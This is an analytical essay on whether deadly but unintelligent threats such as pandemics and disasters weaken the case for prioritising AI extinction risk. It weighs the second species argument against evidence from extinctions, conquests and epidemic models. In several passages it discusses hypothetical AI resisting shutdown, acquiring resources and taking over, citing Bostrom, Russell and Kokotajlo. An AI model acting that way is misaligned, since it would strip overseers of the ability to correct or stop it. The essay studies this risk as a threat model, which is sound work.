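# Do threats that need no intelligence weaken the case for prioritising AI risk?

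## The case for AI risk and the objection from unintelligent threats

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Other catastrophes may kill many millions of people, or even a large share of humanity, but leave the survivors able to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed machine intelligence alongside nuclear holocaust in an early paper on threats to the human future, and many computer scientists and the heads of several AI companies have since come to share his concern about AI.

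Many people don't think AI risk should be a priority, and one of their reasons is that a threat can be deadly without being intelligent. Viruses, earthquakes and famines have killed enormous numbers of people. These critics conclude that stories about a brilliant machine reveal little about where the danger lies, and that AI is one speculative danger among many, several of which are already killing people.

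### The second species argument

The best-known short case for AI risk is an analogy with animals. Katja Grace and two colleagues set it out in steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI. In outline:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours appears, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what could have made that future good will go with it.
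3. AI will become that species.

Dominance here means only that when people and other animals want the same piece of land, people tend to get it. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued that brains explain this better than muscles do. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. He also compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom inferred that the differences between the two brains must be fairly minor. Yet those differences allowed humans to go from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that a further change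 in what does the thinking could also have enormous consequences.

AI Impacts lists several doubts about this explanation. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them in any sense. Human power may also come less from individual brains than from the culture and artefacts that people use to store and pass on knowledge. The point about culture weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because AI systems can also communicate and store information, and the shorter version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds coordination to the abilities that matter. The elephant example is harder to answer because it suggests that extra intelligence brings dominance only past some threshold. Humans are the only species that has clearly crossed that threshold, so the premise generalises from one case.

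Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines substantially more intelligent than they are. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces, he observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Humans can endanger gorillas without hating them, because they want things that gorillas need, such as land.

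Still, humans could lose control without losing everything of value. Powerful countries today don't wipe out weaker ones, as AI Impacts points out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. If a dominant AI had roughly the same goals as humans, losing control to it might even be bearable. So the argument also depends on a claim about the AI's goals.

That claim is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be malicious or broken. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), blames the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. Nobody can specify everything humans care about, and a very effective machine may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, which he admits are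 cartoons, a system with the goal of making humans smile sticks electrodes into their facial muscles. A superintelligence is an AI system much better than humans at almost every cognitive task. A system can be misaligned or superintelligent without being both, but the frightening case combines the two, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* adds that the system must also resist changes to its goal and attempts to shut it down.

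Some critics reject the idea of superintelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this has not protected chimpanzees from humans. Bostrom argued on physical grounds that a superintelligent machine could be built. Neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second while transistors switch billions of times a second, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. These differences give some reason to think machines could exceed human ability, but they don't establish when, or whether, anyone will build one that does.

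A superintelligence could act to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom asked his audience why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity, and answered that "we are an intelligent adversary; we can anticipate threats and plan around them". A superintelligence could do this better than we can. Russell reaches the same conclusion without assuming any survival instinct. A machine will fail at almost any objective if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently capable one would take precautions. Such a machine is a strategic threat, which observes defences and chooses its actions in response to them. A virus or an asteroid is an unintelligent threat, which does not model its victims or plan around them.

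Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and grants that intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans have. People still use the analogy. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, includes seven chains of argument from six speakers in which AI becomes a successor species. In these arguments, humans stop contributing anything unique, become a bottleneck, and end up marginal or obsolete without a war.

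### The objection: a bad inference, and a crowded list

The objection from unintelligent threats is an objection both to the inference from superior intelligence to extinction and to the priority given to AI risk. The first objection is that things without intelligence kill on a vast scale, so intelligence is not what makes a thing deadly, and superior intelligence is the wrong basis for predicting extinction.

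The fullest published version of the objection is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who are academics in Montréal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They deny that superior intelligence is the key factor when one species exterminates another, and cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction. They say a species destroys another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or niche. They argue that none of these applied to AI as it then stood, because AI systems depended on people for energy, chips and maintenance, could not physically hunt anyone, and produced minuscule emissions compared with construction or transport. They add that a superintelligence would presumably recognise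 its dependence on people and try to preserve humanity.

The authors acknowledge that AI's dependence on human labour protects people only while it lasts. They accept that if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres all ran without human labour, a superintelligent AI might decide people were superfluous. They are confident because reaching such an economy would be a long process, and each major step would give humans a chance to notice and intervene.

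Critics apply similar reasoning to AI itself. Richards and colleagues note that AI inside an autonomous nuclear strike system could contribute to millions of deaths, and that a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), describe a closely related Argument from Human Frailty, according to which current and near-future AI becomes seriously dangerous through human limitations such as poor judgement or belief in hype, so takeover scenarios are less urgent. Russell accepts that AI can be dangerous without being very intelligent. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that autonomous weapons "don't have to be very smart" to kill people in huge numbers. But he treated them as a separate, additional danger that doesn't lessen his main concern,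 which is that nobody has a plausible account of how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent set of machines forever.

The objection about priority still stands even if the inference fails. A superintelligence might be able to kill everyone, but the world has many other dangers, a good number of them observed rather than hypothetical, and AI has to compete with them for attention and resources. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made this case in a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He complains that the list of doomsday scenarios has grown to include nanobots, enslaving robots and teenagers who brew viruses in their bedrooms. In his view, overpopulation and resource depletion are already receding, while climate change and nuclear war are real and far from solved. He groups annihilation by AI with the Y2K bug, the date fault in old software that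 was expected to stop elevators and melt down power plants on 1 January 2000 but caused very little trouble. He adds that humanity has limited resources and a limited capacity for worry, so whatever goes to the exotic threats is not available for the urgent ones.

Pinker dismisses AI risk because he thinks the fear confuses intelligence with dominance, not because germs can kill without brains. He argues that the two traits occur together in *Homo sapiens*, but that a designer need not combine them in a machine. He also rejects the scenario in which a machine wrecks the world through a badly chosen goal. He finds it absurd that people could be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it, or that the AI could be so brilliant yet misunderstand what they meant.

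Russell has an answer to most of this. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any objective, so a machine may do both even if nobody gave it a desire for power. It also doesn't have to misunderstand anyone. It may know that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems won't affect its choice unless its objective includes them. Pinker also claims that the safety culture of advanced societies will take care of AI. Russell replied that this culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures, and that it also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. These replies make Pinker's dismissal look too quick, but they don't show where AI belongs on his list.

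The distinction between observed and hypothetical dangers is also less clear than it seems. Pandemics and wars have killed millions, but none has ended humanity, and no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war against each other. Any forecast of a human-caused existential catastrophe is therefore an extrapolation, though pandemics and wars have a long record of mass deaths to extrapolate from, which AI lacks.

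Both sides compare AI to an asteroid. Richards and colleagues observe that a large strike is a known existential risk on which the world spends relatively little, because it is improbable and other problems are pressing, and they think extinction by AI deserves similar treatment. Russell asks what people would do if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, and answers that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Much of the disagreement over priority is about whether AI is more like an improbable strike that could come at any time or a predicted strike with a known date.

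### Three strengths of "prioritise AI risk"

Prioritising a risk means giving it a larger share of the next unit of money, research or political attention than other risks get. People who say they want to prioritise AI risk, however, may be making claims that differ greatly in strength.

At the mildest, people who call AI risk a priority mean that it deserves some effort. That requires a chance of disaster too large to ignore and some work that might reduce it. This is hardly prioritising, since asteroid deflection gets some effort too.

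A more demanding claim is that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. The standard version is a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety made public on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories wanted the prevention of extinction by AI to become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. The word "alongside" puts AI level with the other dangers rather than above them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked for as much effort as the world had devoted to nuclear risk, in addition to work on immediate harms such as misinformation. The sentence is good evidence of what the signatories believed, but it contains no probability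 or budget and reveals very little about how they reached their view.

The strongest claim is that AI comes before everything else. Bostrom came close to it at the end of his 2015 talk, when he imagined people a million years from now deciding that the one thing this century did that really mattered was to get machine intelligence right. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, gives a supporting argument: a safe superintelligence might solve the other existential threats, so money for AI safety indirectly helps with all of them. This argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive in time to be useful and that present safety work makes a good outcome more likely, while the case for vaccine work needs neither assumption. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, repeat the argument and add that resources only appear to be scarce, because AI safety is not an either-or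 choice. That is hard to reconcile with putting AI first, since there is no need to rank threats if nobody has to choose between them.

In *Noema*, Richards and colleagues accept that AI extinction risk deserves some effort. They say that research on it should not stop, and they single out work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without any engineer intending it. But they disagree with the 2023 signatories that existential risk from superintelligent AI should be a global priority in line with climate change, nuclear war and pandemic prevention. They leave room to revise this view, describing developments, such as a fully automated economy, that would make the risk more pressing. Pinker's essay makes no comparable allowance for AI. The dispute between Richards and colleagues and the signatories is therefore over whether AI belongs in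 the same rank as pandemics and nuclear war. Showing that AI risk merits some research does not settle it, because both sides accept that, and showing that AI should not come before everything else does not refute the 2023 statement.

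## Whether unintelligent killers show that intelligence does not matter

In its simplest form, the objection from germs and earthquakes runs like this:

1. Viruses, earthquakes and famines have killed people in enormous numbers.
2. None of them has any intelligence.
3. So a thing doesn't need intelligence to be deadly.
4. So greater intelligence doesn't make a thing more deadly.
5. So the prospect of superintelligent AI gives no special reason to expect mass death.

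The first two lines are true and the third follows from them, but the fourth doesn't follow. Similarly, many people who never smoked die of lung cancer, but that doesn't show smoking is safe.

The case for AI risk depends on the claim that a system whose goals conflict with human survival becomes more dangerous as it becomes more intelligent, if its goals and resources stay the same. Testing this would require comparing more and less intelligent versions of the same threat. Smallpox has no intelligence to vary, so its death toll is not evidence for or against this. Smallpox does refute the claim that only intelligent things are deadly, but the case for AI risk does not make that claim.

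If intelligence means the ability to find effective ways to reach goals, the comparative claim is close to true by definition, because a system that is better at reaching its goals will more often reach the harmful ones. But this leaves open how much power a given gain in ability brings, and whether "more intelligent" has a single meaning. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, says that the idea of runaway self-improvement depends on very strong assumptions about what intelligence is and what role it plays in the world. In an earlier blog post, he asked what sort of quantity intelligence might be. It may be less like mass, which has no upper limit and means the same for every object, than like funniness. People can roughly rank jokes, but they can't imagine one ten times funnier than the best they have heard. AI Impacts makes a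 related point about the breadth of "cognitive abilities": a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic, but this doesn't give it power over anyone.

These doubts count against forecasts of a machine a million times smarter than people. They are weaker objections to forecasts of a machine that is merely better than people at the skills that win conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and designing weapons. Such a machine could exist even if intelligence cannot increase without limit, provided those skills can improve somewhat beyond human level.

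No superintelligence has ever existed, so the fossil record would contain no extinctions caused by one whether superintelligence is harmless or lethal. Richards and colleagues say that changes to the environment generally cause extinctions, but a critic can't infer from this that a superintelligence would be unlikely to cause one.

In one sense, plagues and famines also show that intelligence matters, because what the victims know affects whether they survive. Pinker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that past civilisations could have survived the blows that destroyed them if they had had better farming, medicine or weapons. People once died of cold on top of the materials for a fire because they did not know how to light one. If knowledge decides who survives an unintelligent threat, it presumably still matters when the threat has knowledge too.

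### Elephants, moths and Devonian plants

Few published critics make the crude argument above. A more serious version uses the counterexamples as evidence about what brings power. If humans dominate because they are smarter, one might expect cleverer species to prevail over less clever ones elsewhere in nature. If they usually don't, human dominance may have some other cause, and the second species argument loses its main evidence.

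AI Impacts points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same comparison with gnats, and adds that elephants don't obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do. She also notes that species exist at every level of intelligence, which would be surprising if the smarter ones always won.

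Elephants and gnats want very little from each other, so neither has much reason to get its way at the other's expense. The example shows that a species can be clever without spreading its control over everything around it, but it doesn't show what happens when a clever species and a less clever one are in direct conflict.

The Late Devonian plants that Richards and colleagues cite changed the atmosphere more than 350 million years ago and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species need not be intelligent to destroy more intelligent ones. However, the plants were a whole kingdom of life rather than one species competing with another, and they did their damage by altering the air that everything else depended on. Humans could not change the atmosphere at comparable speed until they had industry,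 which took considerable intelligence to build.

The same authors say they know of no case in which a nonhuman species wiped out a less intelligent one. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions a possible case: some researchers think that dingoes outcompeted thylacines and Tasmanian devils on the Australian mainland partly because dingoes had larger brains. But the human cases are the clearest. A critic can read this as a sign that intelligence rarely drives extinction, while a defender of the second species argument can reply that it does so only above a threshold that only humans have crossed. The record fits both readings, but such a threshold can explain away almost any counterexample.

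Richards and colleagues also object to picturing species as a ladder with humans at the top. They say that species form a web of mutual dependence, and that biologists mostly use "dominance" for relations between members of the same species. This is a fair correction to the vocabulary, but humans can still harm other species by building over their habitats.

### Brain size and extinction

If intelligence helps a species prevail, it should at least help the species survive. Biologists can't test the intelligence of extinct animals, so they use brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in. Their studies seem at first to contradict each other.

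Dembitzer and colleagues compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when humans were spreading and the climate was changing quickly. Brains don't fossilise, so they estimated brain size from the volume of the skull cavity, using data from 3,616 specimens. In a simple regression, living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. The gap shrank to 53% when they allowed for differences between taxonomic orders, and to 14% when they corrected for the full family tree. Much of the raw difference therefore came from which branches of the tree had died out.

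Brain size still helped to predict extinction after these corrections. A model with body mass alone scored 178 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra variables, and adding brain size improved the score to 136 (lower is better). Body mass was clearly more important, and bigger animals were more likely to die out. But the relatively small-brained American mastodon died out, while the larger-brained elephants of Africa and Asia survived.

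Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found what looks like the opposite. They scored 474 living mammal species from 0 to 4 by their status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then used path analysis, which compares models of how factors influence each other and separates direct effects from indirect ones. In the models that fitted best, larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies and later weaning, which were associated with a greater risk of extinction. Animals that breed slowly can't easily replace the ones that people kill.

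Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no direct effect of brain size across the whole sample. But among the 94 primate species, larger brains went with greater vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for slow breeding. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also links larger brains to higher risk, across threats that include farming, construction and hunting.

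The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues had no extinct species in their data, so they could not account for small-brained species that had already died out. In *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using 210 species across 64 tropical forests and going back 130,000 years. When they included globally extinct species, small brains predicted loss globally, regionally and from individual forests. When they excluded these species, brain size no longer predicted which of the rest had vanished from a region. Only 11 of the 210 species had died out worldwide, so the long-term result depends on a small number of losses.

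Research by Eric Abelson suggests that the conditions have changed as well as the sample. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes his study of 224 carnivore species, which covered extinctions from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Species with larger relative brains were much less likely to die out, although brain size made little difference among the largest tenth of species. In an earlier study of living mammals, Abelson had found that species with larger brains were in greater danger of extinction. He suggests that human pressure now outweighs any advantage of a larger brain, since cleverness can't help an animal whose habitat is poisoned or gone.

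These studies count against the idea that the smarter species always does better. A large brain has drawbacks, and whether its benefits outweigh them depends on the circumstances. But nearly all of the studies measure the intelligence of the potential victim, while the second species argument is about the intelligence of the threat. The modern results fit that argument quite well. Primates are among the most intelligent animals, but their intelligence has not protected them from humans, who are more intelligent still. A critic can reply that breeding speed explains most of the pattern without any reference to human intelligence, and the path analysis supports this for mammals in general.

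### The animals that humans killed off

The disappearance of the largest land animals is a more direct test, because one side of the encounter was human. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* counts 177 species of large mammal that died out, or vanished from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and attributes these losses to people.

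*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review, reports that researchers have argued about the causes of these extinctions for more than 200 years, and that most current work gives humans at least a contributory role. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* puts more weight on the environment and points out that scientists have few direct dates for when each species disappeared. Without good dates, it is hard to tell whether a species died out soon after people arrived or soon after the climate changed.

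The pattern of losses suggests that humans played a large part in them. The losses fell heavily on big land animals in every climate zone but largely spared small animals, sea creatures and plants. Nothing similar had happened in the previous 66 million years. The losses were also worst in the Americas and Oceania, where the animals had never met humans. Schowanek and colleagues found the highest survival in African forests and the lowest in Central and South American forests, and they suggest that animals that had long lived alongside people had adapted to them.

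The human effect may go back much further. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) examined four million years of fossils and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew. Changes in vegetation also correlated with the extinctions. Brain size increased over time in this record, so anything else that increased over the same period could produce a similar correlation.

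If humans did cause most of the later losses, they did it with stone tools, fire and cooperation, against much bigger and stronger animals, which is hard to explain without giving cognition a central place. There is no sign that anyone planned the extinctions. Hunters who wanted meat could wipe out a slow-breeding species without knowing it. Humans have tried hard to get rid of rats and never managed it, so how easily the victim can replace its losses seems to matter as well as how clever the attacker is. Humans share many of the traits that doomed other large mammals, including long pregnancies, late weaning and single births, though they also have numbers and a global range that no mammoth ever had.

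### Emus and conquistadors

Critics also cite a case in which humans lost. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski described Australia's 1932 campaign against emus. The government sent soldiers with machine guns to Western Australia, where the birds were ruining wheat crops. The emus scattered into small groups and were hard to hit. The army withdrew after killing perhaps a thousand of some 20,000 birds, and Cegłowski judged that the emus had won.

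The story shows that intelligence does not automatically lead to success. The soldiers had few guns, a huge area to cover and limited patience. The emus survived because killing them all was never worth the trouble. When Australia switched to paying bounties, hunters killed tens of thousands, and farmers put up fences to protect the wheat. A species that can try one method, see it fail and pick another has an advantage that doesn't show up in the first battle. The emu case is evidence against a misaligned AI winning quickly with few resources, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could keep trying.

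The Spanish conquest of the Americas is harder to classify. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used it to argue that a small group can take over a large region without an overwhelming advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Both exploited local divisions. Cortés had tens of thousands of indigenous allies when he besieged the Aztec capital, and Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

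Readers replied that smallpox explains much of the conquistadors' success. It reached the Aztec capital in 1520, killing the emperor and a large part of the population before the siege began. In the Andes, an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Both conquests therefore combined an unintelligent threat with a strategic one, and we can't observe what would have happened with only one of them. In Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s. The people there had long shared diseases with Europe, so disease can't explain his success, though better ships and guns explain a lot of it.

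None of these conquerors was more intelligent than the people he conquered. They had better weapons and wider experience of war and diplomacy, and in the Americas they were helped by a disease they didn't understand. So the conquests are poor evidence that raw intelligence brings control, but they suggest that a fairly modest lead in technology and strategy can be enough. That matters for AI if AI systems would have such a lead. The conquests also show that causing the most deaths is different from gaining control. Smallpox killed far more people than Spanish swords did, but the Spanish ended up ruling and took the silver mines.

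### What less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one?

Geoffrey Hinton often expresses the worry by asking how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He says he knows of only one good case, a baby and its mother. The baby can control her because evolution has made its crying very hard for her to ignore.

The example gives some hope, since it shows that a weaker party can stay in charge if the stronger party cares about it in the right way. Hinton has since suggested that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI. But evolution shaped these instincts over millions of years, as most of the mothers whose instincts failed left fewer descendants. Developers would have to produce the same result on purpose, in a system very unlike a mammal.

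Other people have cited parasites in reply. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism, can make infected rodents less afraid of cats, which the parasite needs to reproduce. It influences a much more intelligent host without understanding anything, but this influence depends on a long evolutionary history with that host. Humans have no such history with AI, although unlike a parasite, they can read and edit the system before they switch it on.

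Politicians give orders to scientists and generals who may be smarter than they are. Grace points out that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn just $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power.

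One reply is that humans are too similar for these comparisons to mean much. Grace doubts this, citing chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That gap is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random. Under the Elo formula, a player who is *D* points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, so a player 2,000 points behind should score about one point in every 100,000 games.

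The chess example shows that humans can differ a great deal in ability, but it also shows how decisive ability becomes when both sides start with the same pieces. People in politics and business rarely start with equal resources. A president has an army, courts and a salary budget, and a brilliant civil servant who wants to seize power has to overcome millions of people who would side with the president. The politician example is therefore mostly about institutions. It gives people a reason to keep AI systems from having property, votes or command of weapons, and it is reassuring only while AI systems have none of these.

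Grace also uses corporations to argue that the standard case for AI risk proves too much. Large companies pursue goals, do things no individual could do and don't share all of humanity's values, so much of the case would apply to them as well, yet people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control. Defenders can answer that companies are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Grace accepts that such differences might save the argument, but says it would then have to include them.

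### Culture, and how many minds it takes

The culture objection is that humans owe their success more to shared knowledge than to individual brains. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he inherited the discoveries of millions of people, along with banks, telephones and laws that let strangers cooperate. On this view, a machine as clever as one human would gain very little from its intelligence alone. Grace estimates that a lone human-level mind would achieve about "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

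If this is right, some familiar scenarios look implausible. The Manhattan Project took around 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. There is no reason to expect a single AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to outdo whole societies at inventing weapons. People will also have AI tools of their own, so the fair comparison is between an independent AI and humans with the best tools available.

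The reply is that culture is itself a product of cognition, and a chimpanzee, for example, can't benefit from a library. AI systems may be better placed to use culture than people are, because they can absorb a large part of what humans have written. Grace's best guess is that they will easily outdo humans both at drawing on this knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But she adds that people pick up habits and skills by living in a society, and some of these may never appear in text. She also says that AI systems might not receive wages or legal rights, in which case the profits from their work would go to their owners and the systems would have a harder time building up power.

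So the culture objection changes the threat more than it removes it. The danger depends less on how clever the best single machine is than on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and how much of it serves goals that people didn't choose. In Grace's two extreme cases, AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems with the capability of a million modern civilisations probably could. The second species argument includes no estimate of where between these a real population of AI systems would fall, or how fast it would get there.

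### Intelligence and the will to dominate

Pinker complains that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, and he is right that the two are separate. A chess program plays far better than any human but has no drive to take territory. The evidence about brains, mammoths and conquistadors does not show that a more intelligent system must want to rule.

The critics' own examples show that a species can do terrible harm without wanting to. The plants of the Late Devonian had no will to power, and the people who hunted the last giant sloths presumably wanted food. In both cases, an activity took away something other species needed. Russell argues that having resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any objective. If he is right, an AI could also take away what other species need without being megalomaniacal. Grace gives the example of one agent that wants everything to be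 red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the agents have a reason to fight.

It is less clear whether a real AI would act on such a reason. Grace thinks that taking over the universe would help with her own goals, including finding good romance, but that it would take so many resources and so much effort that the idea is laughable. An AI might need less of both, but it is unclear whether takeover would then be its best available plan. She also doubts that useful AI systems have to pursue goals so single-mindedly. A system could tidy a house by following many rules for particular situations, without searching for new ways to get houses tidied. Companies may prefer such systems, because an assistant that pursues its instructions by any means available is a liability.

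Commercial pressure also pushes in the other direction, because an AI that can work out its own strategy saves its owner the work. Grace expects the market to produce AI with more independence than is good for society, though perhaps not an extreme amount. In 2022 she judged existential risk from AI to be a reasonable concern overall, but couldn't see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". Pinker's distinction means that anyone who predicts a takeover has to argue separately for the AI's motives, because superior intelligence doesn't imply them. It doesn't justify putting AI in the same category as the Y2K bug.

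## How disease, disaster and violence kill, and what limits them

About 60 million people died in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. Infections account for a large share of deaths in any year. Researchers on the same project, the Global Burden of Disease study, estimated that there were 13.7 million infection-related deaths in 2019. Pneumonia and other infections of the lower airways killed at least 2.49 million people that year, according to *Trends in the Mortality, Deaths, and Aetiologies of Lower Respiratory Infections*. The World Health Organization attributes about 1.2 million deaths in 2024 to tuberculosis and about 600,000 to malaria. A new disease can quickly add millions more. Deaths from all causes rose from 55.2 million in 2019 to 65.9 million in 2021, largely because of COVID-19.

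Violence and natural disasters kill far fewer people. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicide victims in 2021. *UCDP* (2026), a release from Uppsala University's conflict data program, gives around 244,600 deaths in organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before (Semafor, *Conflicts at highest level since WWII*, 2026). That count leaves out people who die of hunger or disease because a war has destroyed farms and hospitals. Disaster deaths vary most from year to year. The international disaster database EM-DAT recorded about 86,000 in 2023, more than half of them in the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, but only about 17,000 in 2024.

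Infections kill far more people each year than any AI system has, but a yearly death toll is a poor measure of extinction risk. About 130 million people are born each year, more than twice as many as die, and the world's population has kept growing despite tuberculosis and malaria. To end humanity, a threat would have to kill nearly everyone, or leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

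### Why epidemics stop

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is with the basic reproduction number, R0. *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology* (Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2015) defines it as the average number of new cases that one infected individual causes in a population where everyone is susceptible. A disease can cause an epidemic if its R0 is above 1, but can't spread if it is below 1.

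As an epidemic goes on, more of each sick person's contacts have already had the disease. Once the susceptible share of the population falls below 1/R0, each case leads to less than one new case on average, and the epidemic starts to shrink. It keeps infecting people on the way down, but it normally ends before it has reached everyone. If survivors stay immune, the share of the population that catches the disease at some point, *z*, satisfies the final-size relation:

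*z* = 1 − exp(−R0·*z*)

This follows from the chance of escaping infection. Each infected person passes on enough infection for R0 people, so if a share *z* of the population becomes infected, the average person faces R0·*z* exposures. If exposures fall on people at random, the chance of getting none is exp(−R0·*z*), which equals 1 − *z*, the share of people who never become infected.

For R0 = 3, the solution is about 0.94, since 1 − exp(−3 × 0.94) is also about 0.94. If the disease kills half the people it infects, about 47% of the population dies. In a world of 8 billion people, nearly 3.8 billion would die, which would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history. But more than 4 billion people would survive, including nearly 500 million who never caught the disease.

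A more contagious disease leaves fewer people uninfected. With R0 = 10, only about 360,000 of the 8 billion would escape infection, and with R0 = 15, which is typical of estimates for measles, only about 2,400 would. So the relation does not rule out a disease that leaves almost no survivors, but such a disease would also have to kill nearly everyone it infected. Measles spreads extremely well but kills only a small minority of the people it infects, while rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people.

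The calculation assumes that people mix at random and carry on as normal while others die. Both assumptions make a large epidemic look worse than it would probably be. Frightened people stay at home, governments close borders, and some communities are remote enough for the disease to miss them.

Deaths can also stop a disease by thinning out its hosts. Heesterbeek and Roberts explain a model that the ecologists Roy Anderson and Robert May published in 1981. In it, one infected host causes β*H* new infections per unit of time. *H* is the density of hosts, and β measures how easily the infection passes between them. The host remains infectious for an average time of 1/(α + μ + γ), where α is the extra death rate caused by the disease, μ is the death rate from all other causes and γ is the rate of recovery. Multiplying the two gives the number of new cases per infected host:

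R = β*H*/(α + μ + γ)

The disease can spread only if R is above 1. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for *H* gives the threshold host density, (α + μ + γ)/β.

Suppose that infected animals die or recover after ten days on average, so α + γ is 0.1 per day, and that μ is small enough to ignore. If β is 0.001 per day for each animal per square kilometre, the threshold is 100 animals per square kilometre. A herd at a density of 300 has an R of 3 and suffers an epidemic. If deaths bring the density down to 80, R falls to 0.8 and the disease dies out while most of those 80 animals are still alive. A deadlier strain that killed its hosts in five days would need a density of 200 to spread, unless it was also easier to catch.

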